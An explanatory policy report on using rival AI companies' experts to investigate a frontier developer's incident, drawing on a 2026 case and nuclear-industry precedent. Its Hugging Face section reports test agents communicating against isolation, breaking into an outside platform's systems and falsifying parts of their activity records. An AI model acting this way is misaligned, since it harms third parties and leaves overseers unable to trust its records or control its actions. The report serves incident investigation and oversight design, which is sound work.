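# Using Rival AI Companies' Experts to Investigate a Competitor's Incident

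## What using a rival's experts means

Using a rival's experts means asking people who work for one AI company to help explain what went wrong at another. Older industries do something similar. Aircraft makers send engineers to crash inquiries, and nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. In AI the practice is new and its rules are unsettled. The argument for it is that a handful of companies train the most powerful AI systems and employ many of the people who understand that work. Objections arise because those companies also compete, which gives a rival's employee a stake in the findings.

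### Frontier developers and incidents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are the usual American examples. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures computation, which is only a proxy for ability, and the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year.

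In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or acted outside its authorised limits. California's term "critical safety incident" is narrower. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's internal parameters, or loss of control of a model, where death or injury follows. It covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A system that breaks into a stranger's computers and injures nobody might not meet California's definition, but it counts as an incident here. In the best-known case of this type, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that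 hosts AI models and data, as Buie-Moltz recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

The affected developer is the company whose system was involved in the incident. A rival expert is someone who currently works for a frontier developer that competes with the affected developer. The lead investigator is the body, usually public, that runs the inquiry and is responsible for its conclusions.

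### Why governments run short of experts

The main American body for testing advanced AI is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article also reported that in November 2026 the American centre had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research. Other counts, including the think tank IFP's, add a loan from a federal technology fund to reach about $15 million. IFP estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

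Most of that money would go on people. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for a technical hire, or about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, the $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty specialists and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation able to recruit them for "tours of duty".

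Better pay would close only part of the gap. IFP points out that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because they compete, and that the briefings officials do get tend to be infrequent and sanitised. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce a failure, because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the findings of a government workshop that drew more than 400 participants in May 2026. Telling a meaningful difference between two runs from ordinary variation takes practice with frontier-scale systems, which people mostly get by working inside frontier developers. An inquiry may also need many specialists at once for a few months, and a small standing office can hardly keep that many in reserve.

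### Five forms of help

A rival expert can help in several ways, which differ in how much the expert learns about the affected developer and how much the expert's own judgement shapes the findings.

A blind question exposes the least information. The investigator asks an expert a technical question without naming the company or case it comes from. Suppose a log shows a model repeating one request hundreds of times. The investigator might ask what usually causes this, and which further records would help tell the possible causes apart. The expert needs no documents and learns almost nothing about the case. But the field is small, and after a week of press coverage an engineer at a competing company may well guess the source. The investigator also has to know enough to ask a good question.

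Rerunning a test in the rival's own laboratory is more demanding, because the rival's staff must work from a description of what the system did and try to produce the same behaviour, in the affected developer's model or in their own. A partial precedent dates from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models, an exchange that OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for tendencies such as self-preservation and willingness to support human misuse, which used simulated settings that lacked some of the usual external safeguards.

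A new agreement was under negotiation in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks. According to Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each company would test the other's commercial models through the ordinary API and keep none of the data. Neither this agreement nor the earlier one concerned a particular incident, so they show less about how a rival's experts would investigate one. The model that failed may never have been released, in which case access to commercial models would not cover it. The rival can also reveal its own secrets, because its choice of tests shows what it knows how to look for.

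An adviser to the lead investigator sees only what the investigator decides to share. Much of the work is helping the investigator judge which records to demand, whether the affected developer's explanation makes sense, and whether a draft finding contains a technical mistake. The adviser has no vote but can still steer the inquiry by influencing which questions get asked, and outsiders will find private advice hard to check.

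An expert who examines evidence on site works in the affected developer's offices, reading transcripts of what the system did, studying training records and interviewing staff. The nearest example in AI involved outsiders who were not rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that after the Hugging Face incident two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last. American air accident investigators do admit interested companies at this stage. Under their party system, the companies supply technical staff who work under the investigator's direction. In industry safety, peer review means that staff on loan from other companies inspect a company, usually as a routine check rather than after an accident.

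Using a rival's expert is riskiest when the expert sits on the panel that signs the findings. A panel member can expect to see whatever the panel relies on, including material that is never made public, and shares responsibility for the conclusions. The report also carries a competitor's signature, which the affected developer's lawyers will point out.

### Who else could be asked

A rival expert is someone who currently works for a competitor of the developer that had the incident. The developer's own staff know the system best, and every inquiry needs them as witnesses, but they also have the most to lose from the inquiry.

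Former employees of frontier developers have much of the same knowledge and no longer draw a salary from any of the companies, though some keep shares and many still owe their old employer duties of confidence. Governments already rely on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their makers intend, is head of AI safety at the American centre. Past ties can still count against a person. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director, which Transformer links partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

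Most academics don't work for a competing AI company, but few have trained a frontier-size model, and some depend on these companies for research money or computing power.

An independent evaluator, such as METR, is an outside organisation that tests models or examines incidents and is not itself a frontier developer. These organisations come closest to what an investigator would want, but the limits of their independence are easy to overlook. The Associated Press observes that AI companies can restrict evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and companies. Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the companies. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, with access like an employee's, and the two already run a joint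 business group. A group of evaluators has argued against this sort of overlap in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A rival's expert has a larger stake than most evaluators, but that stake is obvious to everyone.

### Exaggeration, trade secrets and antitrust

A rival's expert may exaggerate because of a conflict of interest, which arises when someone with a duty to judge fairly also has a private stake that could sway the judgement. The expert may gain if customers leave the affected developer, and may also own shares in the rival company. The conflict exists whether or not it sways the expert, so the usual remedy is recusal, which means standing aside from the case, and asking for it does not imply dishonesty. Even an expert acting in good faith may exaggerate, because engineers easily mistake their own company's habits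 for the normal way of working and see another company's different habits as careless.

A government can act on an interested party's claim before anyone has checked it. In June 2026 the US government issued an export order that effectively suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) traces the order to another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards and says that no systematic evaluation lay behind it. Sexton objects that the public had no way of knowing whether the order rested on evidence, but he does not claim that the report was exaggerated.

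A rival may also have reason to be lenient. Frontier developers build their systems by broadly similar methods, so a finding against one can lead to new rules for all, and an expert whose own employer has had the same trouble may prefer to call the failure minor. Anthropic has disclosed that its models got into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests, as Tom's Guide notes, so an Anthropic engineer judging OpenAI's incident would be judging a problem similar to one at their own company. An expert could also both damage the competitor and protect the industry by blaming the incident on a mistake peculiar to that company.

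Exposing trade secrets is a different kind of harm, and it can happen even when the expert is honest. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from them. For a frontier developer, this might be its method of preparing training data or the results of an expensive failed experiment. Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration, but protection ends once the information is public. The owner can sue someone who takes the secret improperly or breaks a duty to keep it. Competitors are free to work out the same thing independently, which makes it hard to prove later where an idea came from. An expert who has read a competitor's training records will remember some of what was in them after returning to a job where that knowledge would be useful.

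Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear outside evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, but a rival's expert already works at another. Investigators cannot simply leave the secrets out, because what a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. One partial answer is a clean team, a small group that may see a competitor's secrets but may not do related commercial work. Another comes from California's law, which lets a company black out trade secrets in published safety documents but requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

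Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries, aims to stop companies from suppressing competition through agreements or unfair dominance. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide customers, as illegal whether or not anyone was harmed. The Act also forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. It does not forbid competitors from meeting or working together on safety.

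Rivals' experts can cause trouble in an inquiry through what they learn and what they agree on. They may learn competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as prices, plans and release dates that would help rivals coordinate or compete less. An engineer reading an incident timeline might discover that the affected developer's next model is six months late, and the engineer's employer could then delay its own release or raise its prices. The experts' recommendations can also cause trouble. If they propose that nobody release a certain type of model for a year, and their employers comply, the result may look like competitors agreeing to withhold a product. When the heads of several AI companies publicly agreed in September 2026 that the race should slow, critics called it a cartel, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. That was a political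 charge and not a legal finding, but competitors who jointly judge a rival should expect it too.

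## Deciding whether a rival's experts are needed

A rival's expert brings a conflict of interest, a risk to trade secrets and possible antitrust problems, so a lead investigator should first find out whether someone else could do the job. The answer can differ between questions in the same inquiry. Tracing which computers an AI system broke into takes a security specialist, and many of them work outside the AI companies. Explaining how training produced this behavior takes someone who has trained such systems, and far fewer people have done that.

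### Matching questions to knowledge

The investigator starts by listing the questions the inquiry has to answer, in terms narrow enough to show what an answer would require. "Why did the model misbehave?" is too broad to assign to anyone. "Did training reward the model for following instructions from other agents?" points to particular records and to people who can read them. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

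Next the investigator notes what knowledge each question needs. Questions about training methods need someone who knows how the choice of data and rewards shapes a model's behaviour, which people mostly learn inside frontier developers. Engineers at many ordinary software companies know agent software, the programs that give a model its instructions, tools and limits. Evaluators and statisticians can do log analysis, which means reconstructing events from records. Security specialists know how intruders move through a network and what normally stops them.

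The investigator then names the least conflicted source able to answer each question. A sensible default is to try government staff first, then academics and independent evaluators, then former frontier-developer employees who no longer hold shares, and current employees of rivals last. The affected developer's own staff are needed as witnesses in any case. The order may change for particular people, since an evaluator who relies on the affected developer for future access may have more at stake than an engineer who left the industry years ago. If only a rival's expert can answer, a blind question may be enough.

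Before bringing in a rival's experts, the investigator should also ask why the question is still open. If the affected developer has withheld the records, or nobody has had time to read them, a better-qualified person will face the same obstacle. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the four things an evaluator of frontier models needs, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the other two are sufficient access and the freedom to publish. A rival's expert has the expertise but little independence. Access and freedom to publish depend on the affected developer's consent, or on an investigator with legal power to demand them, whoever the expert works for.

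### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is a useful test of this procedure because both the company and outside investigators published long accounts of it. OpenAI was running a security benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents are asked to break into software through a specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

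OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, none of whom worked for a frontier developer. It agreed on seven questions with them: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

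By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning and actions. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the material.

OpenAI supplied the records in stages. On the first visit, at the end of July, it provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, they sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated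 the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, in mid-August, it used a simple search to pull out nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They could then match 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and they thought six more came from agents in the set.

The late material changed the investigators' findings. They learned only from the fuller set that agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of their own activity records. They had also thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' projects, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. An engineer from Google or Anthropic who had seen only the earlier transcripts could easily have made the same mistake.

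The investigators could not question or test the internal research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them directly. Their private report quoted the models' reasoning more than a hundred times, and OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts in the public one. OpenAI also removed some figures from the public report, along with some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

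The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. When the two sides agreed the terms on 29 July, OpenAI set the period to be covered as 26 June to 13 July. A week later it said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had broken further into its infrastructure after 13 July. Those events stayed out of scope. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help.

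Three people could not read all the records in the time available, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained errors that the team took some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had. They thought a human researcher with enough time would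 have avoided most of the errors.

Mother Jones judged the investigation incomplete and quoted Greenblatt's later remark that the AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's criticism mostly repeats limits the investigators had already published. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outside report describes that prompt only in general terms.

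The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. In a footnote, though, they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their substantive findings, but an evaluator that works by invitation has a reason to be lenient, even if no competitor employs it.

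### What a rival's expert could have added

The table applies the procedure to the seven agreed questions and to three that the agreement excluded. The judgements about sources are inferences from the published record.

| Question | Knowledge needed | What limited the answer | Least conflicted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release them? | Little beyond the records | OpenAI removed some training details | OpenAI staff as witnesses, checked against logs |
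| What instructions did the agents have? | Agent software | Limits on what the report could print | Independent evaluator |
| What happened, and in what order? | Log analysis, security | Late transcripts, missing times for individual actions | Independent evaluator with a security specialist |
| How did the agents reason? | Log analysis | Volume, reliance on AI analysis | Independent evaluator |
| Did they hide their actions? | Log analysis, agent software | Records that agents may have altered | Independent evaluator with a security specialist |
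| Did they collaborate? | Log analysis | Late transcripts | Independent evaluator |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Security, test design | Little | Academic security researchers |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Training methods | Excluded | Former frontier employee, then a rival's expert |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | Security, agent software | Excluded | Government or private security specialist, with a rival's expert for comparison |
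| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Log analysis across companies | Excluded | Evaluator with access to several companies |

On the seven agreed questions, a rival's expert would probably have added speed and a second opinion. Most of what went wrong came from missing records and too few hours. A rival could have lent more readers, but so could a university or a security firm. The investigators also worried about relying on an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI agents. An easier remedy than bringing in a rival's experts is to run another company's model on a sample of the same records and compare the answers. This requires OpenAI's consent and safe handling of the data, but none of the other company's staff.

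How the behaviour arose in training is a separate question. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from agents they had no reason to obey. The investigators could not pursue this idea because it was out of scope. Someone who has trained large agent systems would know whether this side effect is common, what it looks like early in training and which records would confirm it. An investigator could ask much of this as a blind question, without showing the expert any OpenAI documents. But the expert could then say only what tends to happen. Finding out what did happen at OpenAI would require its training records, which OpenAI would probably be especially reluctant to show to a competitor's expert.

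It is harder still to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. About a week passed between the height of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were behind it. To tell whether that was unusually slow, an investigator needs to know how quickly other frontier developers would notice the same thing. Those developers' staff are the people who know, but they also have the most to gain from concluding that their own company would have done better. Investigators could instead treat the rival as a witness, ask for its own detection times and test records, and do the comparison themselves. They could then check each company's figures without relying on its opinion of a competitor.

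An inquiry into the wider pattern needs records from several companies, which no single rival has. The investigators mention in passing that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general's claim is an allegation, but a lawsuit can compel a company to produce records that invited investigators can only request.

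The remaining limit was time, since six days was far less than a full investigation could take. The Decoder reports that METR itself had acknowledged that such an investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### The supply of independent help

If independent evaluators can answer most questions, the investigator needs to know whether enough of them are available, and on what terms. The choice of evaluators widened on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) who would work inside the company.

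Each outside assessor has a limited subject. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own behavioural tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. These details come from announcements quoted in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which praises the choice of assessors and criticises the terms.

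The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI responded to the criticism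 by saying that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

In an incident inquiry, the subjects assessors may examine matter as much as the access they get. METR had proposed analysing internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Assessors on site could still help an investigator, since they will know the company's systems and staff when the next incident occurs.

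Anthropic has gone further with METR. Since October, six METR employees have had company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require them to remove only certain kinds of information that the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture (how they are designed). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details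 when the stakes justify it. Anthropic would presumably be more concerned about an engineer from OpenAI than about METR, a non-profit.

Anthropic's other main evaluator is Accenture, which works through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the work will include testing models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture could supply far more staff than non-profits can, but its independence is more doubtful. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Anthropic's model Claude under the agreement that set up the two companies' joint business group (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture does not need Anthropic to survive, but a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product on which it has built a consulting practice.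 In an inquiry into an OpenAI incident, Accenture's position would be closer to a rival's than to an academic's.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But the same few organisations keep doing this work, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model that METR had assessed at Anthropic later caused an incident, METR would know the system better than any other outsider, but it would also have to ask whether its own assessment had missed a warning. The investigator could turn to Apollo or Transluce instead, if they had people free.

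Government cannot easily fill the gap. OpenAI supplied the Hugging Face investigation with free model use worth about 4% of CAISSI's $10 million annual allocation, which covered six days' work by three people. A public inquiry that paid for its own model use, to avoid depending on the company it was investigating, would spend a large part of such a budget on a few incidents.

Former employees are another source, though not always a neutral one. Thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the terms of the November assessments. Such people may know exactly which records an investigator should demand. But they may also have a grievance, as well as the usual duties of confidence, so an inquiry would do better to hear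 them as witnesses than to appoint them as advisers.

### What rivals can find from outside

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. This exercise is the best available evidence of what one frontier developer can learn about another's models without entering its offices.

According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for self-preservation, support for misuse, flattery of users and the ability to get around safety checks. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave cause for concern. Most of the models tested, with the exception of o3, flattered users to some degree. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to break their safeguards, invented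 facts or engaged in manipulation. Claude did well on the order of instructions and often declined to answer when its answer might have been wrong. The article also says the tests took place during a dispute, as Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month over a possible breach of its terms of use.

The results suggest that competitors can test each other and report favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones, even when relations are poor. However, each company had a reason for restraint because it knew the other was about to publish findings on its models, whereas after an incident only one company is examined. The tests also measured general tendencies in finished products, and they did not include GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model.

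Such testing would have covered little of the Hugging Face incident. A rival could have examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but even OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. A rival could instead have run its own agents on ExploitGym, in a sealed environment with human supervision, to see whether they also began to cooperate without permission. This would have helped show whether the problem was specific to OpenAI, without exposing any of its secrets. The rival might prefer to publish the results only if its agents behaved well, so the lead investigator would need to approve the design beforehand and receive the complete records regardless of the outcome.

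## Working through an industry body: the nuclear power model

Testing from outside can help show whether a fault is unique to one company, but explaining what happened requires people who can read the affected developer's records. An investigator could recruit those people from rivals one at a time after the incident, while lawyers dispute each choice. Alternatively, the companies could set up a standing body before any incident, with staff borrowed from its members and rules on pay, secrecy and conflicts of interest already settled.

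American nuclear power has the fullest example of such a body. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help one another run them more safely. Writers on AI regulation already borrow a good deal from nuclear power, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes studies of nuclear regulators' powers, liability law and incident reporting. The institutions that the industry built for itself are more relevant to someone who needs expert help with an inquiry.

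### Three Mile Island

The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when maintenance work at the Pennsylvania plant's second reactor shut down the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. Someone had left two valves closed, which blocked the emergency supply. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. The instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water when it was losing water through the relief valve. Over about two hours the water boiled away until it no longer covered the fuel. *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980) describes this sequence. It appeared in EPRI Journal, the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, which the country's utilities had founded in 1972 to do research for them.

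Within days, the industry had organised a national effort to help with the recovery and analyse the accident. That effort led to the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC), which handled the technical questions, and INPO, which dealt with how companies operated their plants.

NSAC borrowed staff from competing companies. James Mallay, one of its project managers, was on loan from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the damaged reactor and whose design was under suspicion. He had once managed safety analysis there. William Sugnet, who ran NSAC's work on estimating the likelihood of accidents, was on loan from Westinghouse, a competing reactor maker. Harvey Wyckoff came from Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility. Such a mix is useful because one person knows how the reactor was meant to work and another knows how a different company solved the same problem.

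But the two companies also shared an interest in the future of nuclear power. Fifteen months after the accident, the magazine's editor wrote that people now fully understood it and that it had been less dangerous than it first seemed. The main article, which drew on material from NSAC's staff, presented the accident as an unlikely coincidence of separate faults. When engineers later got cameras and tools into the reactor, they found that about half the core had melted. Nobody could see inside it in 1980, so the mistake doesn't prove bias. Still, the industry had an obvious motive to make this mistake, and bringing in a competitor's staff didn't protect against it, because the competitor had the same motive.

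President Carter also appointed a commission of inquiry, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, which examined the accident separately from the industry's experts. It recommended, among other things, that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, since meeting the legal requirements was not enough. Three Mile Island is therefore a precedent for rivals helping to analyse an accident while a public body reaches its own conclusions.

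### What INPO does

INPO is a non-profit organisation whose members include every operator of a nuclear power plant in the United States, but it has no legal authority over them. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by Congress's audit office, found that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO told companies what to achieve, left them to decide how, and relied on peer pressure and shared experience to make them improve.

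INPO also collects reports of incidents, picks out those that could happen elsewhere and warns its members. In June 1989, for example, an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, made worse when a maintenance crew put a cable in the wrong place, stopped two of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The company had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent out a report in late September. In December, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, decided that the industry needed a warning. While drafting it, they discovered that INPO had already sent one.

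The NRC then dropped its own notice. According to GAO, it did this about 12 times in two years, while issuing about 180 notices. Plant operators lost no information, but the public did, because the NRC's notices were public and INPO's were available only to its members and a few others. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already issued one. GAO acknowledged that much of the factual information was already public, since plants had to report events directly to the NRC.

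The NRC also relied on INPO when deciding how many inspections to carry out. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine how managers controlled ten plants. It then cut these inspections to between three and six a year, because INPO had begun similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more comprehensive than their own. An NRC team visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplied water to the plant's steam generators, and the inspection had not detected that such extensive failures were possible. The NRC concluded that inspectors needed to examine the hardware, and it replaced these visits with detailed inspections of particular safety systems. GAO did not blame INPO for the failures, but the episode suggests that peer evaluation of this type can establish that a company manages safety well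 and still miss a defect in its equipment. At a frontier developer, visiting peers might find sensible rules for testing agents but miss a flaw in the test environment.

GAO found no evidence that, as of 1991, the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at plants had to read each evaluation but could not take it away or use it as grounds for enforcement. NRC staff described INPO's findings as very general and could not name a case in which reading an evaluation had led them to pursue a serious problem. They said inspectors at the plant usually knew about such problems already. An AI regulator with no inspectors on site could not assume the same.

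### Secrecy and the *Critical Mass* case

INPO officials told GAO that publishing their reports would make the reports worse. They said plant staff would be less candid, and a company criticised in public would become defensive and might focus on meeting legal requirements instead of exceeding them. These fears are reasonable, although INPO benefited from secrecy. They also apply to an AI incident, since engineers may tell a visiting colleague about a mistake that they would never admit in a public document.

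There was a long legal dispute over whether the government could keep INPO's reports confidential. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 1984 the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC for INPO's reports on plant events. The NRC refused. INPO had provided the reports voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not share them without its consent.

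At the time, judges in Washington used a 1974 test that treated commercial information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The campaigners had a good answer to the first point, because the NRC licensed the plants and could order their operators to hand over the reports. Two appeal panels in turn sent the case back to the trial court. The second asked for evidence from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

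The full D.C. Circuit appeals court then took over the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, and decided it in 1992 by seven votes to four. The majority kept the old test only for information that companies must give the government. It treated information they give voluntarily as confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public, and required the agency to prove this custom. INPO's reports met this new test. The majority reasoned that people who volunteer information will stop doing so if the government breaks their confidence.

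The campaigners had warned that agencies and companies could use such a rule to keep information from the public, by agreeing on voluntary reports where the agency could have required them. They alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, objected in her dissent that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, with no judge asking whether the custom was reasonable.

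The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993), the Justice Department told federal agencies that two standards now applied, depending on whether the supplier had to provide the information. That distinction has mattered less since 2019, when the Supreme Court, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. The ruling made it easier to protect information that companies had to hand over.

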